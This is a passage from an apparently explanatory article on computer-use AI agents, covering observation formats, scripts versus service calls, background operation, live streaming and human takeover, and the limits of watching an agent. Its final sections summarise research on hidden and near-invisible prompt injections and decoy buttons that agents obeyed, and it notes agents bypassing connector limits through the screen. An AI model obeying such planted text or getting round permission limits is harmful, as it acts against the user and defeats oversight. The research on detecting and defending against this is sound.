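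Takeshita and colleagues report the largest advantage for the tree. Their agent completed about 25 of the 358 tasks from screenshots, 56 from the ordinary tree and 74 from a compressed tree that used 22% as many tokens. Much of this advantage is probably due to the model they used. In the example they analyse, the screenshot agent recognised the right button but gave inaccurate coordinates for it. Current models complete more than 80% of the tasks in the revised OSWorld from screenshots alone, so they have much less to gain from a tree that saves them having to work out where to click.

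A better model can also make use of a longer observation. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 15 to 18 points higher with full HTML than with the tree, while most of the open models did worse. Enomoto and colleagues examined the failed actions and found that gpt-oss-20b referred to many more nonexistent elements when given the long HTML. GPT-5.1 made few more of these errors, and it tried less often to click elements that were behind something else. The HTML included the style setting that determines which element is on top, which the stronger models probably used to avoid blocked buttons.

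They also checked whether the models did better with HTML only because of its tagged format. When they put the tree in that format too, the gap for GPT-5.1 narrowed from 17.5 points to 13.3, so most of the gap came from the content.

Results also depend on the kind of task. HTML helped mainly with filtering and sorting lists and reading charts, and tended to hurt with filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue. In the tests by Takeshita and colleagues, the agent completed none of the 15 email tasks using screenshots, four using the ordinary tree and seven using the compressed one. On tasks involving several applications, it completed 10.8% with each of the three. A developer can't pick the best observation from a benchmark average, particularly as all of these models are older than those now at the top of the leaderboards.

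### Missing elements, canvases and dialogs

The accessibility tree depends on work that many website developers don't do. *Building Browser Agents* reports that many live sites fall short of the accessibility guidelines, usually because nobody made the extra effort. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), a paper on training web agents, reproduces a listing of a shop's administration page that includes a link with no name, possibly an icon. A simplified version of the listing leaves out the link, so an agent working from that version couldn't know it exists. A listing can also contain text that no person would see on the page.

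Some content has no useful entry in any tree. Anthropic's examples are interfaces drawn on a canvas (an area that a script draws on directly), video, remote desktops, very long lists that load as the user scrolls, and frames from other websites. If the hotel showed its rooms on a floor plan drawn on a canvas, the tree might contain one element for the entire plan. Anthropic recommends using screenshots and coordinates for such content.

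Dialogs cause a subtler problem, because the tree can list a dialog's buttons alongside those of the page behind it, while on a screen the dialog is visibly in front. In one test by Takeshita and colleagues, a flight-booking site opened with a privacy notice, and the agent with the ordinary tree kept trying to use the search form behind it. In the hotel task, an agent could make the same mistake by requesting the second "Cancel booking" button again while the confirmation dialog was open.

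Their compressed tree handles this with rules. The program compares the new listing with the previous one. If more than 30% of the earlier elements are still in place, it treats the screen as the same and any new elements as a possible dialog. It adds 2 points for each new element with a type such as "dialog" or "menu", subtracts half a point for each heading, image or paragraph, and gives extra weight to buttons with labels such as "OK" or "Cancel". If the total is at least 1, it treats the new elements as a dialog. The hotel's dialog would score 1.5 from its own type and its heading, before the program counted the buttons. The privacy notice was there from the start, so the program would have had to find it by keywords such as "cookies" and "accept".

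With dialog detection alone, the agent completed 13.4% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with the ordinary tree. It did better only when dialog detection was combined with both pruning and grouping. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the rules, which came from screens in nine kinds of application, may not transfer well to others.

A hybrid agent, which receives both the tree and a screenshot, is the usual way to fill all of these gaps. The screenshot shows the unnamed icon, the floor plan and the dialog in front, while the tree supplies exact targets for everything it covers. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues, adding the screenshot to the tree improved scores by only 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.9 for GPT-5.1 at high effort, but it used only about 11% more input tokens.

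A hybrid trace is more useful to a reviewer than either record alone. Playwright can add the position and size of each element to its listing, so the harness could draw a box around ref_9 on the screenshot and write "Cancel booking, 18–20 April" beside it. The harness has to capture the listing and the screenshot at the same moment. If the dialog opens between the two captures, they won't match, and the model will have to choose its next click based on two different states of the page.

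## Working through code and direct connections, with the screen as a fallback

An agent that picks its targets from a screenshot or a page listing still has to operate the interface one control at a time. If the model can write a script or call a function that the hotel provides, one action can replace many of those steps, which leaves fewer chances for error.

Suppose every step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. All n steps then succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of the time. If one call replaces 17 of the steps and is as reliable as a click, the task takes four steps and succeeds 92% of the time. To match that with 20 steps, each step would have to succeed 99.6% of the time.

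Real runs don't fit these assumptions very well. An agent that notices and repairs half of its errors effectively fails on 1% of steps, and would complete 82% of the 20-step tasks. Some errors also don't depend on the number of clicks. A model that has misunderstood which booking the traveller means will put the wrong booking into the call too.

### The cancellation as a script

In the set-up OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, the developer gives the model a tool that accepts a script. The model writes JavaScript that uses Playwright to control a browser, or Python that uses PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys, to control a desktop. The harness runs the script in an isolated environment and returns any text the script printed, plus any screenshots it passed to the `display` function. The browser stays open between scripts and can keep their variables, so a later script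 can reuse a list of bookings that an earlier one collected.

An older version of the guide, written for GPT-5.4, also recommends scripts for work that involves inspecting the DOM. It advises developers to expose only the helper functions the model needs, including one for asking the user a question.

A model that already knew the wording of the hotel's dialog could cancel the April booking like this:

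```
const row = page.getByRole("listitem").filter({ hasText: "18–20 April" });
await row.getByRole("button", { name: "Cancel booking" }).click();
const dialog = page.getByRole("dialog");
const text = await dialog.innerText();
console.log(text);
if (text.includes("18–20 April")) {
  await dialog.getByRole("button", { name: "Yes, cancel" }).click();
}
```

The script finds the list item with the April dates and presses its button. It then copies the dialog's text into the log and confirms only if the text contains the same dates. A batch of coordinate clicks would confirm without this check, though even with the script, the model won't see the dialog's text until the script has finished.

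A reviewer who can read code can check all of this before the script runs. The model could also have selected the button by position with `.nth(1)`, which means the second match because Playwright counts from zero. A reader who didn't know this might think it meant the first.

PyAutoGUI scripts are much less informative, since they usually contain coordinates. A script saves the model from making a decision between clicks, but each click can still miss. OpenAI's sample includes an instruction for the model to inspect a screenshot before acting and to check the screen after a short group of actions, but a harness that merely runs the scripts won't enforce this.

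### The cancellation as a service call

If the hotel offers its own functions to agents, the model doesn't need the website. It might call `list_bookings`, receive a booking number for each stay, and then request:

```
cancel_booking({"booking_id": "H-4821"})
```

Many services use a format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to describe the functions they offer to models, which lets a model use them without custom code for each service. In its products, Anthropic calls ready-made links to services "connectors."

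A direct call to cancel a hotel booking bypasses the website's confirmation dialog. If the hotel states its cancellation fee in that dialog, the traveller may never see the fee. The hotel could instead offer two functions, one that returns the fee and one that cancels the booking, and the harness could ask the traveller to confirm before calling the second.

A booking number also makes it safer to try again after a dropped connection. A second attempt on the website could cancel the March booking by mistake, but a second call with H-4821 can't, whether or not the first call went through.

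The three methods leave different evidence:

| Method | What a person can read beforehand | What appears on screen | What only the hotel's log shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click at coordinates | A position, which means little without the screenshot | The dialog, then the changed page | Whether the hotel saved the cancellation |
| Playwright script | The dates it looks for and the condition for confirming | The same, very briefly, if the browser has a window | Whether the hotel saved it, and when each request arrived |
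| Service call | The function and the booking number | Nothing, and a bookings page left open may still list April | What the hotel did if its reply never arrived |

The harness can record the call and the hotel's reply, which is better evidence than the "OK" after a click. The reply may still not match the actual booking, so a careful verifier would read the booking again afterwards.

### Connectors first

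Anthropic has built this preference into Cowork, the part of its desktop product in which Claude carries out tasks for a user. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude uses a connector if one is available, then a browser, and operates the screen only when neither will work. Anthropic's example is Slack, the workplace chat service, where Claude can fetch messages through the connector in seconds but takes much longer and makes more errors when it goes through the Slack window. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to prefer an application's plugin or MCP server, if it has one, for fetching data and for repeatable operations.

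When the connectors it needs are available, Claude does most of the work through them and the screen hardly changes. Someone watching the screen sees Claude click mainly when it had no better route, so they may see only a small and unrepresentative part of the run.

### Operating an application in the background

Even when the agent uses an application's window, a person at the same machine may not notice. A simulated click normally joins the same stream of input as the physical mouse, and the pointer jumps to wherever the click lands. In *Inside macOS window internals*, Bonacci (2026) explains how his company, Cua, avoids this on a Mac with a driver, a program that delivers the agent's input. The driver sends the click to one application and makes that application ready for input without bringing its window to the front. Like Tactile, it uses the accessibility tree to trigger a control's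 action directly where it can, which works even when other windows cover the control.

Some programs don't accept input this way. For Blender, a 3D graphics program, and for many games, the driver has to bring the application to the front briefly, and Cua warns that the pointer visibly jumps. On Linux desktops that use the Wayland display system, the driver may be unable to control which window receives the input. In that case it refuses the action to avoid typing into the wrong application.

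In Cowork, Claude works in the background by default on macOS 15 or later. It generally waits while the user is typing, and asks permission the first time in a session that a task needs the full screen. Users who prefer Claude to take over the screen visibly can choose the "Full control" setting. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always on coding agent* reports that several agents can work in parallel on one Mac while its owner uses other applications.

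A background driver is convenient, but it removes a kind of monitoring that people used to get without trying. When an agent uses the only pointer, anyone at the desk can see it move and windows open. With a background driver, the traveller could be writing an email and not see the agent cancel the March booking in a window behind it.

Some drivers draw a second pointer to show where the agent is acting. Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, can do this, but it turns the second pointer off by default on Macs, where it wastes processing time, and on Linux desktops with the older X11 display system, where it can block the user's input. With the second pointer off, the user sees no sign of activity when the agent works in a covered window.

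When Codex works on a locked Mac, it unlocks the machine temporarily and covers every display, so a passer-by can't see or use the owner's desktop. The person at the machine can't watch the run either, but can interrupt it by touching the keyboard or pointer. Codex then locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the owner has unlocked it by hand.

The answer alone may not show whether the agent used the application. In a tutorial by Cua, an agent operates a calculator and reports the result, 42. Cua points out that a correct answer doesn't prove the agent used the calculator. The model could have done the sum itself. The driver's report can also be wrong. On Windows, an ordinary Hermes process can't click in a window that runs with administrator rights, but the attempt still returns a success message and the screenshot looks normal.

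### Comparisons on the same tasks

The most careful comparison found that agents using calls completed fewer tasks than agents using the screen, at least with the commands available at the time, which complicates the case for calls. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same goals, starting files and final checks for both groups. Zhou and colleagues instructed one group to work only from screenshots, with mouse and keyboard, and the other to use a library of ready-made commands for each application without editing the files directly.

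The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command agent, GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. These are different models, but three models attempted the tasks both ways:

| Model | Screen only | Commands only | Average time, screen | Average time, commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
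| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |

With the same model, working from the screen roughly doubled the success rate but took longer. The harness also differed, so the interface may explain only part of the gap.

Much of the trouble came from missing commands. The original library could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the final checks tested. In a sample of 80 failed command runs, Zhou and colleagues attributed 93.8% to commands that were missing or didn't behave as documented. When they repaired the library, the success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They used information from the final checks to decide what to repair, so this is an upper bound on what a developer could expect.

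Results also varied widely by application. In a game editor, GPT-5.5 using commands completed every task, while GPT-5.4 using the screen completed 84.2%. On web tasks, GPT-5.5 completed only 35.3% and GPT-5.4 completed 88.2%. Any model, however good, would fail in the same way if a hotel offered `list_bookings` but no way to cancel a booking.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested a mixed agent in *MCPWorld*. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source applications, with a limit of 300 seconds per attempt. The interface agent could run shell commands as well as click, the call-only agent could use only the applications' MCP functions, and the mixed agent could do all of these.

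| Steps a person needs | Tasks | Interface and shell | MCP calls only | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All | 201 | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

The interface agent's performance fell far more on long tasks than the call-only agent's did, as the compounding argument predicts. But the call-only agent's lead on the longest tasks was only two tasks out of 45. The mixed agent's seven-task lead over the interface agent is more convincing.

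The reasons for failure support the argument less well. Yan and colleagues attributed only 5.1% of the interface agent's failures to imprecise cursor positioning and 18.6% to the time limit. They attributed most of the rest to poor reasoning, which a shorter sequence of actions doesn't necessarily fix. Missing functions caused almost half of the failures in the call-only runs.

In both studies the two kinds of agent had different operations available. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) removed that difference in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. They built software for four unusual tasks, such as steering a camera through a simulated building and selecting parts of a 3D scan, and offered every operation both as an on-screen control and as a text command. With the same Gemini Flash model, the on-screen version scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher on two tasks and 4.0 and 1.2 points lower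 on the other two. This software was built for agents, and an old accounting package may be much harder to operate by clicking. Still, together with the repaired commands in the study by Zhou and colleagues, the result suggests that which operations an agent has available matters more than whether it uses the screen or commands.

That favours mixed agents, provided they choose well between the routes, which they often don't. *OSWorld-MCP* added callable functions to the OSWorld tasks, and according to *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), even strong models used them on only 36.3% of tasks. The same paper cites a finding that simply adding functions can make a screen agent worse. Training may help. *UltraCUA* (2025) describes models trained to combine clicks with function calls, and attributes most of their improvement to the combination.

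Mixed agents can also leave a better record for reviewers. The agent in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) processes a file with commands and then opens the result on screen to check it, which gives a reviewer an image of the outcome. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness that returns the changes in the accessibility tree after an action, which gives the reviewer a short text record of what the action did.

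### Inspecting and restricting a call before it runs

With fewer steps, a person also has fewer chances to notice a mistake. A script can cancel every booking in the account before anyone has read the page, and a series of service calls can do the same without showing anything on the screen. People who distrust these designs have a point that a slow agent clicking on a visible screen is at least easy to follow.

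The harness receives the whole script or call before anything runs. Typed calls, which have a fixed function name and named arguments, are the easiest to control. A rule could allow `cancel_booking` once, for booking H-4821, and reject everything else. The rule works at any speed and doesn't need a person watching.

In Hermes, from Nous Research, the user can approve a list of applications, websites and typed tools in advance for repeated jobs. The driver refuses anything outside the list. If the file containing the list is missing, the session fails at the start instead of continuing without limits.

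The reply is weaker for scripts. The reviewer can see a loop but not how many bookings it will find, and a filter that looks for forbidden commands may miss code that does the same thing another way. Limiting what the script can reach is safer. OpenAI tells developers to isolate the browser, list the permitted sites and actions, and enforce limits in the environment that runs the code. A developer could go further and replace the script's general access to the page with a single function that cancels the April booking, which would make the script close to a typed call.

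A fallback to the screen can undo these restrictions. If the connector blocks cancellation of the March booking, an agent with access to the traveller's browser could still cancel it on the website. OpenAI prevents Codex from operating terminal applications through the screen because it could use them to get around the rules on shell commands. Anthropic warns of a similar problem in Cowork, where there is no sandbox (an isolated environment) between Claude and the user's applications. Claude might click a link in an email program it has permission to use, and the link might open in Chrome, which it does not have permission to use. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. The limit on cancellations therefore has to cover the browser and the screen as well as the connector, or the hotel has to enforce it on its own server.

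## Streaming the agent's display to a person

A rule against extra cancellations can only stop mistakes its author thought of. Someone watching the agent's display might notice other problems, such as a banner saying the April rate is non-refundable, or an agent that has started filling in a loyalty-card application. They don't need to read code or logs. If the display also accepts their mouse and keyboard input, they can take over immediately and finish the job.

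People from many professions seem able to follow an agent this way. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people set tasks for pairs of agents on cloud desktops and then judged the recorded runs. When three people separately judged the same 100 runs, their agreement on whether the agent had done the task correctly was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges evidently understood what they saw in similar ways, though they also had a summary of each step and could have agreed on wrong judgments.

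### From the program to the viewer

On a virtual display, the picture reaches a person as follows:

1. Firefox sends its window to a display server, the program that manages the screen, as it would on any Linux desktop.
2. The display server, here Xvfb, writes the pixels into a block of memory called a framebuffer.
3. The harness copies the framebuffer whenever the model needs a screenshot.
4. A streaming program reads the same framebuffer and sends the picture to the person's viewer.

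Anthropic's first reference implementation used VNC (Virtual Network Computing), a remote-desktop system, to stream the agent's display. Willison (2024) tried it on the day of its release in October 2024 and described it in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*. One command started a Linux desktop in a container, and a web page showed a chat with Claude beside a view of that desktop. The view used noVNC, a VNC viewer that runs inside a web page, so the person watching didn't need to install a viewer.

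Developers still use this arrangement. In OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026), Xvfb and VNC run on a rented remote machine, and the agent loop runs in the developer's notebook.

VNC's protocol has a single drawing operation, which puts a rectangle of pixels at a given position (Richardson and Levine, 2011, *The Remote Framebuffer Protocol*). Suppose the hotel page greys out the April row, an area of 600 by 60 pixels. At four bytes per pixel, that rectangle takes 144 KB before compression, while a full 1280 by 720 picture takes 3.7 MB.

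The server sends an update only when the viewer requests one, and it can answer several requests with one update. A viewer on a slow connection therefore gets fewer updates instead of falling further behind. But the server skips short-lived states, so if a confirmation dialog opened and closed between two updates, the person watching would never see it.

### Video and browser screencasts

WebRTC, the technology web browsers use for video calls, streams the display as video. A program captures the screen at a fixed rate, an encoder stores mostly the differences between frames, and the viewer's browser decodes the video. Steel's *Live Sessions* specifies 25 frames per second for the cloud browsers the company rents out.

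Encoding video takes computing power, which can slow down the agent's browser. Kernel, another provider of cloud browsers, runs them on servers without graphics processors. When it tried 1080p displays (1920 by 1080 pixels) with live view and recording, the browsers slowed down. The live view and the recorder share a display, and Kernel found that if one changed the resolution, the other could crash or produce corrupted output. Kernel now locks the display size during recordings.

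A browser can also supply the pictures itself. Chrome's debugging interface, the Chrome DevTools Protocol, has a screencast function that sends images of the page as it changes, even in a headless browser. *Streaming*, from the documentation for agent-browser, a tool that agents use to control a browser, describes a live view built on this function. If a new frame arrives before the previous one has been sent to a viewer, the tool skips the older frame for that viewer.

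A screencast shows the web page but not anything that the browser or operating system draws around or over it. Steel says it abandoned screencasts partly because native alerts and permission dialogs were invisible, so agents appeared to get stuck for no reason. Steel was promoting its replacement, but AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found the same limitation. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser adds OS-level interaction capabilities* (2026) lists print dialogs and native alerts among the things that the debugging interface can't handle alone, and announces screenshots of the full desktop. If the hotel's site used a native confirmation dialog, a traveller watching a screencast would see the agent press "Cancel booking" and then apparently do nothing.

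The simplest method is to show the person the screenshots that the harness already takes for the model. This adds almost no work, but the picture updates only once per step, and a batch of clicks shows up as a single change.

### Bandwidth, delay and storage

On a busy page of 1280 by 720 pixels, agent-browser needs about 54 KB for a frame at a JPEG quality setting of 80. At ten frames per second, that gives:

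54 KB × 10 × 8 ≈ 4.3 megabits per second

54 KB × 10 × 3,600 ≈ 1.9 GB per hour

At a quality of 20 and a size of 640 by 360, a frame takes about 9 KB and an hour takes about 320 MB, but small text such as the booking dates may become unreadable. A run of 100 steps with one screenshot each would take only 5.4 MB at the higher quality. Encoded video usually takes much less data than separate JPEGs, because most of a desktop stays the same from one frame to the next. At an assumed rate of one megabit per second, an hour of video takes 450 MB.

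Large frames also cause delay on a slow connection. Suppose the traveller's connection carries one megabit per second and a round trip takes 0.1 seconds. In agent-browser's most cautious mode, the server waits for the viewer to acknowledge each frame before sending the next. A 54 KB frame takes 0.43 seconds to arrive and the acknowledgement adds 0.1, so the traveller gets about two frames per second. With 9 KB frames, the rate is almost six. The default mode doesn't wait for acknowledgements, but a viewer that stalls may have to work through old frames before the current one. Each frame carries its capture time, so a developer can show how old the picture is.

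| Method | Frame rate | Delay | Data at 1280 × 720 | What remains afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VNC | Set by the viewer's requests | Grows on slow connections | Depends on how much of the screen changes | Nothing, unless someone records it |
| WebRTC video | 25 per second at Steel | Low, according to Steel, which gives no figure | About 450 MB per hour at 1 Mbit/s | Nothing, unless someone records it |
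| Browser screencast | Varies with the page and the connection | About half a second per frame in the slow example above | About 1.9 GB per hour at 10 frames per second | Nothing, unless someone saves the frames |
| Screenshots for the model | One per step | Until the next step | About 5.4 MB per 100 steps | A picture for each step, if the harness keeps them |

The frame rate matters most for events between steps. If the agent confirms a dialog 0.2 seconds after it opens, a stream of 25 frames per second shows the dialog in about five frames. At two frames per second, there is only about a 40% chance that the dialog appears at all. Nobody could read a dialog in 0.2 seconds, so the extra frames are mainly useful in a recording that a reviewer can pause.

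### Recorded video and page replay

A video recorder can record the same display that the live view shows. In OpenAI's Daytona example, the harness starts a recording before the agent begins. The harness stops and downloads the recording even if the run ends in an error, which is when someone is most likely to need it.

The default settings may not suit a reviewer. Playwright's *Screencast* specifies 25 frames per second for recorded video, but Playwright shrinks the page to fit within 800 by 800 pixels unless the developer chooses another size. A 1280 by 720 page becomes 800 by 450. Playwright can also show a moving pointer, a short title for each action and a box around the element the agent is acting on. These markings help a great deal with the hotel page, where a reviewer would otherwise have to work out from a brief change on the screen which of two identical buttons the agent pressed.

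Page replay stores the page's structure instead of its picture. The usual library, rrweb, saves a copy of the DOM at the start and then a timed list of changes, which a player uses to rebuild the page. If the hotel's site draws its confirmation dialog inside the page, the replay can include the dialog's text even if it was open for only a fraction of a second. A native dialog would be missing, as it is from a screencast, and content drawn on a canvas may be missing too. Steel has moved from page replay to video, and promises in *Past Sessions* that video will avoid missing elements and differences between the replay and the actual session.

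Cloudflare's *Session recording* uses rrweb to record the company's hosted browsers. The developer has to turn recording on, and Cloudflare deletes each recording 30 days after the session ends. Each tab has its own replay, so a reviewer who wants to follow an agent between the hotel's site and the traveller's email has to combine two replays.

AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)*, written for a preview version, describes a video player beside lists of user actions, page structure, error messages, debugging commands and network requests. A reviewer could find the moment when the April row turned grey, then check whether the hotel's server had accepted the request.

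### Where the display is and who can see it

When the agent runs on the user's own desktop, a person at the machine can watch it without streaming, provided it works in visible windows. The agent can reach the user's logins and files, and a full screenshot may include a chat notification or an open bank statement. The harness sends that screenshot to the company that runs the model, and a colleague watching a shared stream would see the same content. *Agents on the desktop*, a column published by DeepLearning.AI, says its writer avoids commercial desktop agents for highly confidential work, partly because of how long the vendors may keep the data.

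An agent can have its own desktop in a separate session on the user's machine. Windows has an experimental version of this called the agent workspace. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the agent gets its own account, and its session uses fewer resources for common operations than a full virtual machine. The agent has limited access to what the user is doing on the main desktop. In the December 2025 preview, it could still request read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures, and Windows asked the user for consent by default. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft also promises a way to monitor the agent and take over from it, which is necessary because the agent's desktop isn't the one in front of the user.

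A remote virtual machine starts with none of the user's files or open windows, and the traveller only has to sign in to the hotel's website there, which limits what a screenshot can expose. But the hotel account, with its home address and payment details, is then open on somebody else's computer, and anyone with access to the stream could see it.

Access often depends on a link. AWS's *Live View* describes a signed link that expires after a set time, which is five minutes in the example in LlamaIndex's *Bedrock AgentCore Browser*, the documentation for a connector to the AWS service. Steel deliberately requires no login for its live-view links, so a developer who pasted one into a team chat would let everyone there watch the session. Steel's *Embed Live and Past Browser Sessions in Your App* tells developers to put the view behind their own access control.

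Someone who is allowed to watch the agent's display may also be able to control it. Steel lets the developer decide whether viewers can interact with the browser. If a traveller shares a link so that a friend can watch, the developer should make sure the friend can't also use it to cancel the booking.

### Taking over the mouse and keyboard

VNC sends pictures from the remote desktop to the person's viewer, and the viewer sends key presses and mouse movements back. The desktop handles these like input from a local keyboard or mouse. The protocol has no rule about whether the person or the agent may act, so both can send input at once, and the desktop processes it as it arrives.

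This can cause the mistake the person wants to prevent. Suppose the March button is 60 pixels above the April button at (640, 412), and the traveller scrolls up by 60 pixels to read the dates. The March button moves down to (640, 412). If the agent had already sent its click to (640, 412), the click now hits March. agent-browser deliberately allows this kind of shared control, under the name "pair browsing", and passes the person's clicks to the browser immediately. This lets the person solve a puzzle the agent is stuck on, but it is risky when the agent is clicking near a cancellation button.

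Takeover is safer when only the person or the agent can send input at a time. On the user's own desktop, the software can yield to the person, as Cowork does when it waits for the user to stop typing. A cloud browser can use separate connections. AWS has one stream for the agent's commands and another for the live view, and the command stream can be enabled or disabled separately. In LlamaIndex's connector, `take_control()` pauses the automation while the person works through the live view, and `release_control()` hands the browser back.

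A takeover, like a stop, should discard any queued clicks. Otherwise, as soon as the person hands back control, the harness might send them to a page that has since changed. The harness must also handle a click that reached the browser just before the takeover, since that click may still open a dialog while the person is working.

The agent doesn't automatically learn what the person did. When the person hands back control, the harness should capture a new observation and discard old element references. It may also need to reconnect to the browser if the takeover broke the connection. Even a correct new screenshot may not be enough, because if the traveller cancelled the April booking by hand, the model finds only the March booking and might cancel that, as it might after a dropped connection.

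The harness can prevent this by adding a message to the next observation, such as "The user took control for 40 seconds and cancelled the booking for 18–20 April." It could get the details by comparing the page listings from before and after the takeover, or by asking the traveller to type a short note. The trace should record the same information so a reviewer doesn't attribute the person's clicks to the agent.

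Takeover is also a common way to sign in, because the person can type a password without giving it to the model. But the harness may still capture secrets if it keeps taking screenshots or recording the page. A one-time code usually appears on the screen as the person types it, and a page replay may store the contents of form fields. The harness should stop capturing when the person takes over to sign in and start again after they hand back control.

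### Watching agents in public

The AI Village is an experiment, run by the charity AI Digest, in which anyone can watch agents use their computers. Visitors can also browse its history. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the experiment has run every weekday since 1 April 2025 and has grown from four agents to more than 15, most of them with a Linux desktop. The agents share a group chat and work towards goals such as organising an event.

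For the first few months, viewers could also write to the agents. Some helped them get unstuck, others sent them on random errands, and a few tried to cause trouble. The staff closed the chat to viewers in August 2025, once newer models could manage without help, but people can still watch.

The Village also produces more activity than the people available can watch. Its 15 agents, each running for 20 hours a week, generate 300 hours of activity weekly. Someone who watched one screen during every live hour would see less than 7% of it. Binksmith acknowledges that there is a great deal the staff don't look into or notice, and AI Digest has released the full transcripts so that researchers can examine them.

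### What the display leaves out

One of the Village's agents, DeepSeek-V3.2, can't process images, so the staff gave it a command line and no graphical desktop tools. It reads and sends email through scripts. A viewer could read its commands, but there is no mouse pointer or email window to watch.

A video of the bookings page also doesn't show when an agent with a desktop makes a direct call such as `cancel_booking`. The list of network requests in AWS's replay wouldn't include the call either, because it doesn't go through the browser being recorded. To see such calls, the person needs the harness's own log alongside the video.

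The display doesn't show the model's reasoning either. A reviewer watching a video of the agent pressing the March button can't tell whether it misread the dates or chose the right row and missed. Anthropic's 2024 demonstration partly addressed this by showing Claude's comments next to the noVNC panel. In one example, Claude said it would use the search box before doing so. Such comments can help a viewer anticipate the next action, but the model may leave out or misdescribe its actual reason.

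The streamed picture also can't show what the hotel has saved. Steel claims of its recordings that "what you see is what actually happened", but this fairly describes only the screen.

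## Do the watcher and the agent see the same thing at the same time?

A live display seems to make an agent easy to oversee, because a person can look at the same screen as the agent and judge each click. That argument has three premises:

1. The agent acts on what the display shows.
2. The person sees the same display.
3. They both see it at the same moment.

If all three premises are true, a traveller who sees the pointer on the April row also knows what the agent knew when it clicked. The first premise is false for an agent that cancels the booking through a direct service call, because it acts on the hotel's reply, which no screen shows. The premise is only partly true for an agent that reads the structure of the page. It is closest to true for an agent that works from screenshots, but that agent can read text that people overlook, and it usually acts on a picture that is several seconds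 old.

### Text that isn't on the screen

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on recognising web agents, points out that an agent that reads the DOM may act on text that a person watching can't see or wouldn't notice. Often the extra text is harmless or even useful. If the hotel's cancellation fee is in a collapsed section of the page, the agent may read it and stop to ask about it, and the traveller may not know what prompted the question.

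Some hidden text is meant for machines to read. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for indirect prompt injections, which are instructions placed in content that a language model will read. Including results from two other search services, they confirmed 15,387 injections. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as comments and metadata. Another 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, but when the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, about three months after the crawl, only 5.1% of these injections were visible. Styling or layout hid 58.6%, and about a third were no longer there.

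Such text is rare. The crawl contained it on 9,676 pages, about eight for every million addresses, although a keyword search will have missed unusual wording. Most of the instructions told the model to produce nonsense, forbade it to reuse the content, or were meant to expose it as a bot. Only 13 were meant to extract data.

To find out whether models obey such instructions, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the affected pages in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the server's full response. The rate was probably highest for plain text because that format removes the clues that a passage was hidden. But about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the full-response runs ended in errors, mainly because the input was too long, and a model can't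 follow the instruction in a run that produces no summary. The models were also only writing summaries, so these rates don't tell us how an agent would behave if it had access to somebody's account and could, for example, cancel a booking.

Software can look for hidden text by comparing the page's structure with its appearance. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser defence that reads each piece of text together with the style the browser has calculated for it. The prototype mainly checks opacity and font size and doesn't calculate colour contrast. This is a significant gap because poor contrast was the most common form of concealment that Khodayari and colleagues found in page elements.

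*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) describes a more direct test. A program hides each listed element in turn and checks whether the screenshot changes. If it doesn't, the listing contains something a person can't see. Of 10,571 elements on 240 screens, 10 made no difference when hidden, and 79, all low-contrast text, made only a faint difference. A text listing can therefore match the screen closely if its developer designs it to.

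The program can't find visible things that the listing leaves out. One of the researchers checked 15 screens for these by eye and found none. A developer would also have to run the program's test before deployment, because hiding elements one by one isn't practical while an agent is using the hotel's page.

### Text too faint for a person

An agent that works only from screenshots doesn't receive comments or metadata, but it may read text that a person looking at the same pixels would miss. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser had treated nearly invisible text in a screenshot as instructions. They showed that the attack works but didn't measure how often. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

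In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether phone agents act on content that people miss. They added misleading content and a decoy button to 13 apps in ways that agents could detect but people would hardly notice. Across 546 tasks, five agent frameworks and three models, agents in the running apps chose the decoy 67.2% of the time on average. None of the 195 people in the user study spontaneously noticed the faint text.

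The 67.2% covers both agents that received the content as accessibility text and agents that saw it in screenshots, so it isn't the rate for faint text alone. It also applies only if an attacker controls the app before the user installs it. The user study is more worrying for anyone who relies on a live view, because the traveller would probably miss the faint text even if a perfect stream delivered it to their screen.

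### Pages that only agents receive

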